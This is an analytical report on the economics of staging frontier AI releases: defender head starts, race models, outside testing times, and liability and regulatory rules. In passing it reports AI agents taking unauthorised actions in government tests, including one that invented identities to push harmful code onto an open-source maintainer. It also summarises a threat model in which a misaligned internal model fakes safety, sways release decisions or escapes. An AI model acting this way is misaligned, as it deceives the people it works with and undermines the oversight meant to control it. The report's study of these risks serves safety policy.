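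Commey sets *m*, the rate at which defenders finish deployment, at 2.5 a year, so an average deployment takes just under five months. If *s*, the rate at which others obtain an equivalent model, is 0.95 a year, defenders have about a 33% chance of finishing first with a 63-day window and about 58% with a 168-day window. Even an endless window would give them only a 72% chance.

Defenders differ far more than this single figure suggests. Anthropic's two-week average for patched flaws is at one extreme. At the other is the volunteer maintainers' four-year backlog, which means a wait of about two years for the average flaw. Keeping *s* at 0.95 gives these results:

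| Average time to finish | 63-day window | 168-day window | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Five months | 33% | 58% | 72% |
| Two years | 8% | 17% | 34% |

The fastest defenders gain almost nothing from extending the window from 63 to 168 days, and the slowest will probably fail either way. Only the middle group benefits much from the extra time. If that group worked twice as fast, it would have a 54% chance of success with a 63-day window, nearly as high as its chance with 168 days at its original speed.

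If attackers found substitutes after an average of six and a half months, in line with the October estimate for hacking, the middle row would fall to 30% for the shorter window and 50% for the longer one. These figures are only illustrations because, as Commey warns, the lag between release dates is not the same as the time a particular attacker needs.

His assumption that a substitute is equally likely to arrive in any week also seems wrong for open-weight models, which tend to arrive some months after the closed ones. If a substitute always arrived after exactly six months, the middle group's chances would be slightly better than before, at 35% in 63 days and 68% in 168 days, but the head start could not be extended past six months. A laboratory that expects such a regular lag has good reason to wait for part of it but little reason to wait longer. The formula also omits faulty patches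 and defenders who leak the model.

### Four policies and 2,048 sets of assumptions

Commey then compares four policies. The laboratory can keep control of the model, give defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. Sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards from published weights, but opportunists may not bother. In this fuller version, harm grows disproportionately with the gap between attackers' and defenders' abilities.

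With his illustrative figures, a head start of 1.72 years is best, and immediate publication with safeguards is a close second. He warns against treating the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he imposed.

He also tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, such as the speed of substitution, the harm from opportunists and the speed of repairs. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, continued control in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the range of each input, which Commey chose rather than estimated, so they are not probabilities. When he narrowed the ranges, continued control was best in only 7.7% of cases. When he widened them, it was best in 32.3%, and publication with safeguards in 33.4%.

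In those results, control won 25.3% of cases in the quarter with the slowest substitution and 12.9% in the quarter with the fastest. Its share varied more with opportunistic misuse, from 2.5% in the quarter with the least to 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Knowing how many unsophisticated people would misuse a model is therefore at least as useful as knowing when a rival will catch up, but a preview with vetted users reveals almost nothing about that kind of misuse.

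Commey's comparison has a more serious limitation for laboratories such as Anthropic. It assumes that all hosted access reaches few defenders and that a head start ends when the weights are published. Claude Fable 5 fits neither assumption, because the public can use it but Anthropic keeps the weights. A public service with safeguards might do better than all four policies if the safeguards stop opportunists without hindering defenders.

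### Why rivals move too early

The analysis so far assumes that substitutes arrive at a fixed rate, whatever the laboratory does. But rivals also react to one another, and each may release early because it fears the other will. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) analyses such a race to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the cognitive work that people do.

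Two players compete. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability *p* the system is safe and brings a prize *V*, of which the other player gets a share *S*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The payoffs are therefore:

- for the first to deploy, (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- for the other player, *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

The expected damage, (1 − *p*)*D*, appears in both lines. A player who compares going first with going second can therefore ignore it, and prefers to go first as soon as

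*V* > *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*p*)

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the winner takes everything, so *S* is zero. A player will prefer going first to going second if the prize exceeds 12.5. If the prize is 30, going first is worth 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 and going second is worth −20. Both players would prefer that nobody deployed, since each would then get 0. But a player who expects the other to deploy will go first and accept the loss of 6.

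Without a rival, the same player would wait for a prize of 37.5, enough to cover the cost and its own share of the expected damage. The two players together should wait for 62.5, because the catastrophe would hurt both.

| Damage to each player | Race begins at | One player breaks even at | Both together break even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

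Making the catastrophe ten times worse does not delay the race. It only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. Uncertainty makes an investor without rivals wait until a project is worth more than its cost, but players in this race act while it is still worth less than its cost.

Players who think they are more careful than their rivals behave even worse. If a player believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, going first seems to prevent expected damage of 10. That cancels the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy for any prize, however small. This reason to rush gets stronger as the danger increases.

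These results depend on the strong assumptions that the players are identical, the winner takes nearly everything, and each player suffers the same damage whoever causes it. Tan also compares only going first with going second at a given moment. In the model, the chance of safety rises with time, but this comparison leaves out what both players would gain if neither deployed for another month. Although the model belongs to the real-options literature, Tan leaves calculating the value of waiting to future work. He mentions a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In that study, the players choose whether to race at all, and mutual restraint is stable if the expected damage exceeds the advantage of moving first.

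The winner-takes-all assumption does not fit current laboratories well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell leading models, and being first by a few weeks has not driven the others out of the market. If the second player gets half the prize, the race disappears from Tan's model. Anthropic also held back Mythos Preview knowing that rivals were catching up, which the model doesn't predict for a player in the suicide region. The model is more worrying for a future system that could give its owner a lasting advantage.

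### The case against a long private lead

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from around the end of June 2026, objects to delay for a different reason. It is mainly about the danger that an AI system, or a small group using one, takes over. It argues that the critical moment comes before any public release, when a laboratory starts using a model internally to develop the next one. If the internal model has the wrong goals, it may pass them on to a much more capable successor. Testing the successor before release could then be too late, because it might be able to appear safe, influence the people deciding on its release, or escape from the company.

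Delaying only the public release does nothing about this danger and may increase it. The laboratory keeps improving its models while everyone else sees only older ones, so governments and the public have less time to understand what is coming. Power becomes more concentrated in the laboratory, and outside researchers can't use the best models for safety work. The essay says that a limited release to partners, as in Project Glasswing, misses most of the benefits of a public release. It tentatively recommends not delaying public release unless the laboratory also slows development and internal use, and says that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it.

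The worked example subtracts 10 for the limited phase but nothing for leaving society unprepared. If the delay made the harm from a later release a tenth larger, staging would be worth 42.8 instead of 46, a small difference. The essay's argument holds only if the effect is much larger. It could be, if the next few models are far more dangerous than the present one, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure the effect in advance.

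The best reply starts from the essay's concession that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. The essay calls the effect over one to five years unclear and predicts that delay will be harmful in the long term. It also rates the risk of global catastrophe from models like Mythos as low. But a laboratory can have good reason to hold back a model that would help thousands of criminals break into hospital computer systems, even if nobody could use it to cause a global catastrophe.

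Public release can also speed up the arrival of substitutes, because rivals can use a public model in their own research or train on its answers. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of its proposal. In Commey's terms, releasing one model may raise *s* for the next. Anthropic tries to limit this by blocking attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities.

A guarded public version answers much of the complaint. *Beware delaying public deployment* counts Mythos as unreleased after four months, but Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a public model of the same class, 105 days after it began using Mythos Preview internally. People could see what such a model could do in most fields, even though Fable 5 did not provide its strongest hacking help. The essay's main worry remains, because neither a preview nor a guarded release restricts what a laboratory does with its models internally.

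### Could laboratories wait together?

If rivals are the main source of substitutes, they could preserve the value of waiting by waiting together. The rates for separate routes add up, so we can estimate the benefit. Suppose 0.50 of the 0.95 comes from laboratories that would join an agreement, and 0.45 from theft and from developers that would not join. If the agreement held, *s* would fall to 0.45, and withholding would avoid 44% of sophisticated attackers' harm instead of 27%. In the worked example, the information from a limited phase would be worth 9 instead of about 1, still slightly less than the phase costs. An agreement among American laboratories that left out Moonshot and Zhipu might achieve even less.

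Each member would also be tempted to leave. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can work, because they leave the reward for going first unchanged. He proposes sharing the prize, for instance through a treaty that gives the second player part of the profits. In the numerical example, a 40% share would delay deployment until the joint optimum of 62.5. Inspections would help while both players were far from deployment, since each could see that it had time for safety work. Close to deployment, though, a player who saw through inspections that its rival was almost ready might rush out an unsafe system.

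Laboratories in the same country also face antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. An agreement to hold back products can look like an agreement to limit supply. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

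Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Altman may well be right about sharing test results or warning one another about attacks. But jointly delaying a release without a waiver is riskier, because it would directly limit what customers can buy.

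## Do laboratories undervalue the safety information?

Rivals and substitutes make a limited-access phase less valuable to everybody. A laboratory may also refuse to pay for a phase that is well worthwhile overall, because most of the harm the phase would prevent would otherwise fall on other people.

In this section, a laboratory undervalues safety information if it would pay less for that information, or act on it less, than someone who counts all harms would. A short test doesn't prove that a laboratory undervalues the information, since a longer test might not be worth running even to someone who counts all harms.

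### How much of the harm the laboratory bears

The worked example had a benefit of 100, a 0.2 probability of a harm of 400, and a limited phase that cost 10 and caught 60% of harmful models. Suppose the laboratory collects the whole benefit but bears only a share *h* of the harm, its internalised share. Releasing a model it knows to be harmful is worth 100 − 400*h* to the laboratory. If *h* is below 25%, this value is positive, so the laboratory would release the model whatever it learned in the limited phase, and the information is worth nothing to it.

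Above 25%, the laboratory would stop after an alarm. Alarms have a probability of 0.12, so the information is worth

0.12 × (400*h* − 100) = 48*h* − 12

This covers the cost of the phase only if *h* is above about 46%.

| Share of harm borne | Release now | Value of the information | Staging, after its cost | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92 | 0 | 82 | Releases now, and would ignore an alarm |
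| 40% | 68 | 7.2 | 65.2 | Releases now, but would act on a free warning |
| 60% | 52 | 16.8 | 58.8 | Pays for the phase |
| 100% | 20 | 36 | 46 | Pays for the phase |

The last row also gives society's valuation. A laboratory that bears 40% of the harm values the information at only 20% of its worth to society, because the laboratory counts less than half of the harm but all of the benefit it would lose by stopping.

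Between 25% and 46%, the laboratory would not pay for the phase but would act on the same finding if someone else supplied it. A government institute that tests models at its own expense could therefore change this laboratory's decision, but not that of a laboratory below 25%.

These thresholds assume that the laboratory collects the whole benefit, as the developer does in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. In practice, customers usually get more from a product than they pay for it. If the laboratory collected only half the benefit, it would act on an alarm once it bore 12.5% of the harm, and would pay for the phase once it bore a third. Its decisions therefore depend on its share of the harm relative to its share of the benefit.

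A laboratory can overvalue the safety information when attackers could use other models instead. If attackers would do a share *u* of the harm with another model anyway, the information is worth only 36 − 48*u* to society. The laboratory's own valuation may not fall, since nobody will blame it for what criminals do with a rival's model. If half the harm would happen anyway, the information is worth 12 to society, but a laboratory that bears a share *h* = 60% of the harm from its own model still values it at 16.8. In this example, a laboratory undervalues the information only if *h* + *u* is less than 1. A laboratory that worries a lot about its reputation may be too cautious with a model that has good substitutes.

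### Optimism and findings that others use for free

A laboratory that underestimates the danger will pay too little even if it bears all the harm. If it puts the probability of harm at 0.05 instead of 0.2, it values the information at only 9, less than the phase costs. If it puts the probability at 0.1, it will pay only if it bears at least two-thirds of the harm, rather than 46%.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are optimists in this sense, but they do not measure that optimism. They quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who expected serious problems in cybersecurity and biology but thought the only way to address them was "to ship product and learn". This sounds more like Gans's case for learning by use than like optimism. In Guerreiro and colleagues' paper, optimism can even encourage testing, because developers expect the results to reduce the public's fears and so make customers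 willing to pay more.

Safety findings are also partly a public good, because many people can use them at once and it is hard to charge for them after publication. Suppose four laboratories have similar models that share a hidden fault, and each bears 40% of the harm from its own model. A test of one model would inform all four decisions. The information is worth 7.2 to each laboratory, so no laboratory would pay 10 for the test by itself. The information is worth 28.8 to the four together and 144 to society. Even if each laboratory could afford the test, it would have a reason to wait for another to pay.

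Publishing a finding can also hurt the laboratory that made it, by giving a regulator grounds to intervene or an injured person evidence for a lawsuit. If an alarm brought an extra loss of 60 in this way, the expected loss would be 7.2, enough to cancel the information's whole value to a laboratory that bears 40% of the harm. That laboratory might then prefer not to look for problems. Some findings should stay confidential, though, such as a working method for defeating a safeguard.

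### Customers, reputation and exclusive sales

Customers who fear damage to themselves give a laboratory a reason to learn about safety. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on protecting it. Its profit is

(θ + μ)*a* − *a*²/2 − *a*/(*a* + *d*) × λ*a*θ − *d*

where *a* is how widely the firm uses AI, *d* is its security spending, θ is the AI's capability, μ is how ready the firm is to use AI, and λ is how costly a breach would be. The first two terms are the gain from using AI. The fraction *a*/(*a* + *d*) is the chance of a breach, and λ*a*θ is the damage. Damage rises with capability because Choi assumes that firms with weak controls give more capable systems wider access to their data.

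If θ and μ are both 2, a firm that ignored breaches would choose *a* = 4. With Choi's illustrative breach costs, a financial firm chooses 1.84 and a hospital 1.00. The hospital would therefore use 84% more AI if a laboratory could show it that its breaches would be no more costly than a financial firm's, so a laboratory that sells AI has good reason to want that evidence.

Customers care less about damage to outsiders than about damage to themselves. If a breach at the financial firm hurts outsiders as much as it hurts the firm, then by Choi's formula a planner who controlled both AI use and security spending would set AI use at 0.53. A regulator who could limit AI use but not raise security spending would set it at 0.26. The firm chooses 1.84, about 3.5 times the first figure and 7 times the second. Choi's firm buys AI rather than making it, but its incentives affect the laboratory that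 supplies it, because customers will press a laboratory harder to prevent harms to themselves than harms to others.

Lawsuits, bad publicity and fear of regulation can partly offset this, because they can cost a laboratory money even when the victims are not its customers. In the worked example, a laboratory will pay for the limited phase if it expects a harmful release to cost it more than about 183. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, so its share of the harm shrinks as the possible disaster gets larger.

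Revenue from exclusive access instead makes the phase cheaper. If the first users paid 6 for early access, the laboratory's cost would fall from 10 to 4, and it would be willing to run the phase if it bore at least a third of the harm. If they paid more than 10, it would run the phase even if it bore none of the harm and intended to ignore every alarm. Running a profitable phase is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory values the safety information.

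Some safety information has commercial value because it shows which restrictions are unnecessary. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same safeguards as Claude Fable 5, except that it let all Opus 5 users search source code for flaws. A laboratory has a strong commercial reason to find out which restrictions it can safely relax, and a weaker one to find out whether it needs more.

### Why a firm might go quiet before a release

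In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) offers a reason for a firm to stop publishing results just before a major release. In the model, a firm knows the true state of its technology, while buyers see only occasional, imprecise results, such as benchmark scores and safety evaluations. The firm decides how often to publish. It can also make a cheap, reversible "patch" or an expensive "pivot" that is harder to undo, such as a new base model. Buyers adopt the product once their opinion of it is high enough.

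Buyers' opinion of a firm drifts predictably between publications and jumps up or down with each new result. A firm whose reputation is already rising towards the point at which buyers will adopt is therefore better off not publishing.

Putting some invented numbers into Buhai's formula shows why. Suppose opinion is at 68 on a scale of 100 and is drifting towards 80, closing about 39% of the remaining gap each month, and buyers adopt when it reaches 70. With no news, they adopt in 11 days. A good result that raises opinion by 10 points makes them adopt immediately, 11 days sooner, but a bad result that lowers it by 10 points delays adoption by 37 days. If the two results are equally likely, publishing delays adoption by 13 days on average.

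Buhai's quiet periods are short, and the firm announces the rule for them in advance, so the silence itself is not a bad sign. A real laboratory rarely announces that it is about to stop publishing, so outsiders cannot tell an ordinary pause from a decision to hold back bad news.

The weeks before a release are also when a warning would help other people most, because defenders could still prepare and regulators could still object. Buhai finds that short quiet periods do not make the firm and its buyers worse off overall, but the calculation leaves out everyone else, including people whose medical records might be stolen. It also assumes that firms do not all go quiet together, and Buhai warns that harm would result if they did. A laboratory could avoid some of these problems by warning governments or rivals in confidence while staying quiet in public.

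The model predicts that publications become rarer before a major release and then arrive in a burst. Buhai explains how to test this with release notes and safety documents but reports no results. Recent cases are mixed. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) when it released GPT-5.5, which fits the prediction, but Anthropic described the dangers of Claude Mythos Preview 63 days before it released Claude Fable 5.

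### How long outside testers get

The time that laboratories give outside testers is one of the few public measures of how much they value safety information. The most complete list of these testing times is in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected the results. Individual entries may still be wrong, and miclchen advises readers to consult the original documents.

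| Model | Outside tester | Reported testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks, depending on the source |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
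| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR mainly tests how well models work on their own, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Every period in the table is shorter, although METR first received GPT-5 about 20 working days before its release.

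The list leaves out the many models whose developers never said how long outside testing lasted, as well as the laboratories' own tests. Anthropic described its safety evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 as its most comprehensive yet, even though the UK's AI Security Institute had only three working days with the model.

Opus 4.6 is also the clearest case of a laboratory going without information that more time might have produced. According to miclchen's list, Apollo Research received its first version of the model 12 days before launch. Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment.

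Anthropic had less decisive evidence about Opus 4.6 than it would have liked. According to its system card, the model had roughly reached the scores meant to show whether a model could automate AI research. The company therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace a junior remote researcher. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model but thought Anthropic's process for making such decisions "is breaking down". Even if a laboratory makes the right choice on poor information, it is less likely to keep doing so.

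Whether these tests were too short depends on how much more time would have improved the chance of catching a harmful model. Suppose two more weeks would raise that chance from 60% to 65%. In the worked example, this is worth 3 to society and 1 to a laboratory that bears half the harm. If the delay costs 2, the laboratory will refuse the extra time when it should accept. But if the extra time raised the chance only to 62%, it would be worth 1.2 to society, less than the delay costs, and the laboratory would be right to refuse. Nobody has published an estimate of this improvement for any of the models in the table.

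### When early findings changed a release

Laboratories have often acted on what they found. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview when its own rules would have allowed release, and it has used outside findings to improve its defences. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reports that OpenAI postponed its open-weight model for a second time in the summer of 2025, and that Altman wanted more time for safety checks. Waiting should be most valuable before an irreversible release like this one. OpenAI waited even though Moonshot had announced the competing Kimi K2 only hours earlier, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

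OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, whose first users were OpenAI's own staff. Their limited use revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. It published the lesson partly to help other developers, so it shared more than the public-good argument would predict.

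Laboratories have also sometimes failed to act on safety findings or to seek them. OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users even though some expert testers were uneasy about it. In September 2026, Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which relies on Financial Times reporting.

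The institute had already shown that its tests could be useful. In August it reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 122 test runs, and 17 of them involved Mythos 5, according to Ticong. In one case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code.

That history makes the refusal look like undervaluation, but there are other possible reasons. Anthropic had just tightened its controls on outside cybersecurity tests, and only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5 had been under a similar restriction when the institute tested it, so the restriction does not fully explain the change. Anthropic was also still studying the problem in its own simulations, where severely harmful actions occurred in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. The company may have thought it already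 had the information it needed, or it may have wanted to avoid another embarrassing report.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI's slowdown of Astra, a model it had not yet released, is the most expensive recent response to safety information. On 7 August 2026 the company determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its models because of such concerns.

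OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring used extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing it monitored. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face.

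Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing needed to investigate that incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Liu (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* ("OpenAI pauses frontier model training for two weeks"), puts OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, or about $74 million a day. Even the higher estimate is only about five hours of revenue.

Delay can cost much more. If a new model would increase revenue by 10%, releasing it two weeks late would cost about $100 million. By this rough calculation, a laboratory would gain little from running cheaper tests and a lot from not waiting for results. That would help explain why laboratories can test extensively in-house yet give outsiders only a week.

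It is hard to judge how much OpenAI gave up by pausing. Liu reports that Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. Some commenters suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a disappointing training run, and outsiders could not check.

OpenAI may also have acted from fear of regulation. TechSpot questioned how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced the slowdown. Sanders posted the threat on 10 August, three days after the decision about Astra, so it cannot explain that decision but may have affected what followed. Members of Congress were also working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), on Rep. Lieu's website. If the threat of regulation did contribute to the slowdown, it had the same effect that a larger internalised share would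 have.

The break-in at Hugging Face was also unusually easy to trace to OpenAI, so OpenAI could expect much of the blame. When a criminal uses a public model to write part of an attack, the victim may never learn which model it was. The slowdown therefore shows that OpenAI will give up speed to prevent accidents of its own, but it is weaker evidence of how much OpenAI would give up to learn about misuse by customers.

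Anthropic did not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company considered its safety measures solid enough to continue without slowing down. In February it had also weakened an earlier commitment to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so commercial pressure alone cannot explain why only OpenAI paused.

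In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). His call for mandatory rules suggests that he did not expect voluntary restraint to be enough.

### An incentive, but not yet a proven pattern

Laboratories clearly have an incentive to undervalue safety information, at least for models without good substitutes. The public record does not show that they systematically act on it. They have delayed releases, restricted models and interrupted training after alarming findings. In the worked example, a laboratory that bore less than 25% of the harm would not do this. Outside tests have been short, which suggests that laboratories bear somewhere between 25% and 46% of the harm, a range in which they would act on a warning but be reluctant to wait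 for one. But the tests would also be short if further testing rarely found anything important.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many more serious problems a longer test would have found. Laboratories could let the same testers continue for a month after each release and record which findings would have changed the decision to release. They would also have to disclose how much each week of delay cost them, since a longer test may be too expensive even if it finds another fault.

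Researchers would also need a list of every serious finding made before release, including those after which the laboratory released the model anyway. Laboratories mostly choose which cases to publish, and they are more likely to describe a danger they fixed than one they accepted. They also do not publish how much they expect a disaster to cost them, or the probability of harm they assumed when they approved a model. The expected cost would help researchers estimate how much of the harm a laboratory expects to bear. Researchers could compare the assumed probability with outsiders' forecasts and with what later happened to see whether the laboratory had been too optimistic.

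## Can liability or regulation correct the laboratory's choice?

A government can make a laboratory pay for the harm its models cause, or it can take over part of the decision to release them. Economists usually prefer the first approach. A Pigouvian tax charges a company for the harm it does to other people, which gives the company a reason to consider that harm in its decisions. Damages awarded by a court have a similar effect.

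Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that such payments fail when developers and regulators disagree about how dangerous a system is. They recommend that the regulator first limit who gets access and then approve or forbid wide release.

### Charging for harm after it happens

The first tax that Guerreiro and colleagues consider equals all the harm that a system turns out to do to households. If the developer and the regulator agree on the probabilities, this tax leads the developer to test, release and withdraw its system exactly when a planner would, because its expected profit now rises and falls with the benefit to society.

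A developer that is more optimistic than the regulator expects a smaller bill. Its error is the difference between their estimates of harm per user, multiplied by the number of users, so it is largest for a full release. A developer that is certain its system is harmless will always release it, because it expects never to pay.

A higher charge can correct a laboratory that is mildly optimistic about the risk. In the worked example, the model has a 0.2 probability of causing a harm of 400. A laboratory that puts the probability at 0.05 would run the limited phase if the charge rose from 400 to about 435, but one that puts it at 0.01 would need a charge of about 1,770. A charge that high would lead a laboratory with the correct estimate to withhold the model, even though staging is worth 46 to society. If the optimistic laboratory's estimate is below about 0.02, no single charge gets both laboratories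 to run the phase.

A developer may also be unable to pay. Guerreiro and colleagues model this limited liability by capping the tax at the developer's revenue. If the laboratory in the worked example earned 100 and could lose no more than that, discovering the harm would save it nothing, so the information would be worthless to it even if it agreed with the regulator about the danger.

Full liability can also make a laboratory too cautious, because some of the benefit goes to its customers. If the laboratory collected only 40% of the benefit and paid for all the harm, it would lose about 7 on average by staging access, so it would withhold the model. Ramakrishnan discusses the significance of such "externalized benefits" for misuse cases in a law review article on negligence and strict liability for foundation models.

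Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts accepted a proper limited phase as reasonable care, a laboratory that ran one and acted on its alarms would not pay for harm the phase had missed. The laboratory with 40% of the benefit would then gain about 25 from staging. The laboratory that puts the probability of harm at 0.05 would also stage, without any increase in the charge. However, a judge would have to know what a proper phase looks like. If 13 days with a few partners were enough, laboratories would run the cheapest preview that satisfied the court.

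### Charging for harm in advance

A second kind of tax depends on the harm the regulator expects, and the laboratory pays it whether or not the harm occurs. In the worked example, the regulator would charge 80 for immediate release, about 36 for release after an all-clear, and 400 for release after an alarm. A laboratory that puts the probability of harm at 0.05 would now run the limited phase, because its own forecast no longer reduces the tax it expects to pay for immediate release.

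This laboratory would be too keen on testing, though. It is more confident than the regulator that the phase will end in an all-clear and a lower charge, so it values staging at 52 instead of 46. It would run the phase even at a cost of 38, slightly more than the information is worth to society. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer also picks the number of testers, and an optimistic developer picks too many.

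The regulator could adjust the tax to correct this, but only if it knew what the developer believed. It could not find out by asking, because the adjustment lowers the tax for pessimists, so every developer would claim to be pessimistic.

A regulator that doesn't know the developer's beliefs can still correct the final release decision by setting a tax at either zero or the full price of the product. For the test, however, a single rate has to apply to developers with different beliefs, so it is right only on average. The paper's appendix describes a tax that does work. It confiscates the revenue of any developer that admits the wrong number of users, so it is in effect a limit on the number of users.

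### Test first, then approve or withdraw

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a rule with two stages:

1. Before release, the regulator compares the benefit of the system with the harm it expects. If the benefit is at least as large, the developer may release the system to everyone. If not, the developer may only test it, on no more users than a planner would choose.
2. After the test, the regulator looks at the results and either approves release to everyone or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

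The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. In the model, even the most pessimistic developer wants more testers than the regulator allows, so every developer admits as many as the limit permits. The limit also works when a developer could not pay for the damage from a disaster, because it does not rely on the threat of liability.

The rule does not require a test of every risky model. If the laboratory in the worked example hosted its model, the regulator would let everyone use it immediately, because the expected harm is smaller than the benefit.

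Regulators already run limited trials of this sort, which they call sandboxes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. American and German authorities use them for self-driving vehicles.

### What the rule takes for granted

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's own estimate of the danger, so in their model the regulator cannot be wrong. But a badly misinformed regulator can do more damage than the laboratory it is correcting. Suppose the true probability of harm in the worked example is 0.2, but the regulator thinks it is 0.5. The regulator would forbid even a limited phase, and society would lose the 46 that staging is worth. An optimistic laboratory left to itself would release the model at once, which is worth 20, so society would lose only 26.

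*Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing advanced AI, acknowledges that companies may also bend regulation to suit themselves. It treats competence as something governments still have to build. It would prepare them for a broad range of scenarios instead of relying on predictions about when powerful systems will arrive and how.

The two-stage rule also assumes that a release can be reversed. For irreversible releases, Guerreiro and colleagues reduce it to a single decision to allow the release if the benefit is at least as large as the expected harm and forbid it otherwise. They give the second period no weight, which removes any reason to test. This is too simple for a laboratory that wants to publish a model's weights, because it can host the model first and publish only if no harm appears. In the earlier two-period example, the single-decision rule would have allowed the laboratory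 to publish immediately, which was worth 40, even though hosting first was worth 100.

Finally, the test has to be able to reveal the harm. In the paper, a system that looked too harmful to release before the test stays off the market if the test reveals nothing. This rule gives the developer a good reason to test properly, but it could permanently ban a system whose main danger is misuse, because testing with vetted users reveals so little about misuse. A regulator that instead approved the system after an uneventful trial would be relying on hardly any evidence.

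Unlike the developer in the model, a real laboratory can influence the test results, so the regulator would need its own testers or at least access to the original records.

### Limits that move with the evidence

A laboratory may also know things that the regulator does not. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a developer that learns privately about a technology while developing it or rolling it out, and that always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would. Neither development nor rollout can be undone. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how quickly, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

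That policy is a fixed fee at the start, no further charge as the developer proceeds, and then a hard limit. Below the limit, the regulator can leave the decision to the developer, because if the developer learns something bad enough to make it stop, the more cautious regulator would want to stop too. A tax on each step could make the developer stop when it should go on.

The hard limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the developer is just confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same evidence, would stop. Suppose each step gains 1 if the technology is good and loses 1 if it is bad, and the developer is 51% sure that it is good. The developer expects to gain 0.02 per step, so it never stops. Suppose also that a bad technology harms outsiders, and that the total harm is 0.01 times the square of the number of steps. The regulator would want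 to stop after about two steps. If the developer continues for 100 steps, society's expected loss is 47.

In the worst case they identify, the developer grows steadily more confident because nothing has gone wrong yet. They think this is a natural way to learn about technologies whose harms are rare and extreme. A laboratory might come to trust a model in the same way after a preview without incidents.

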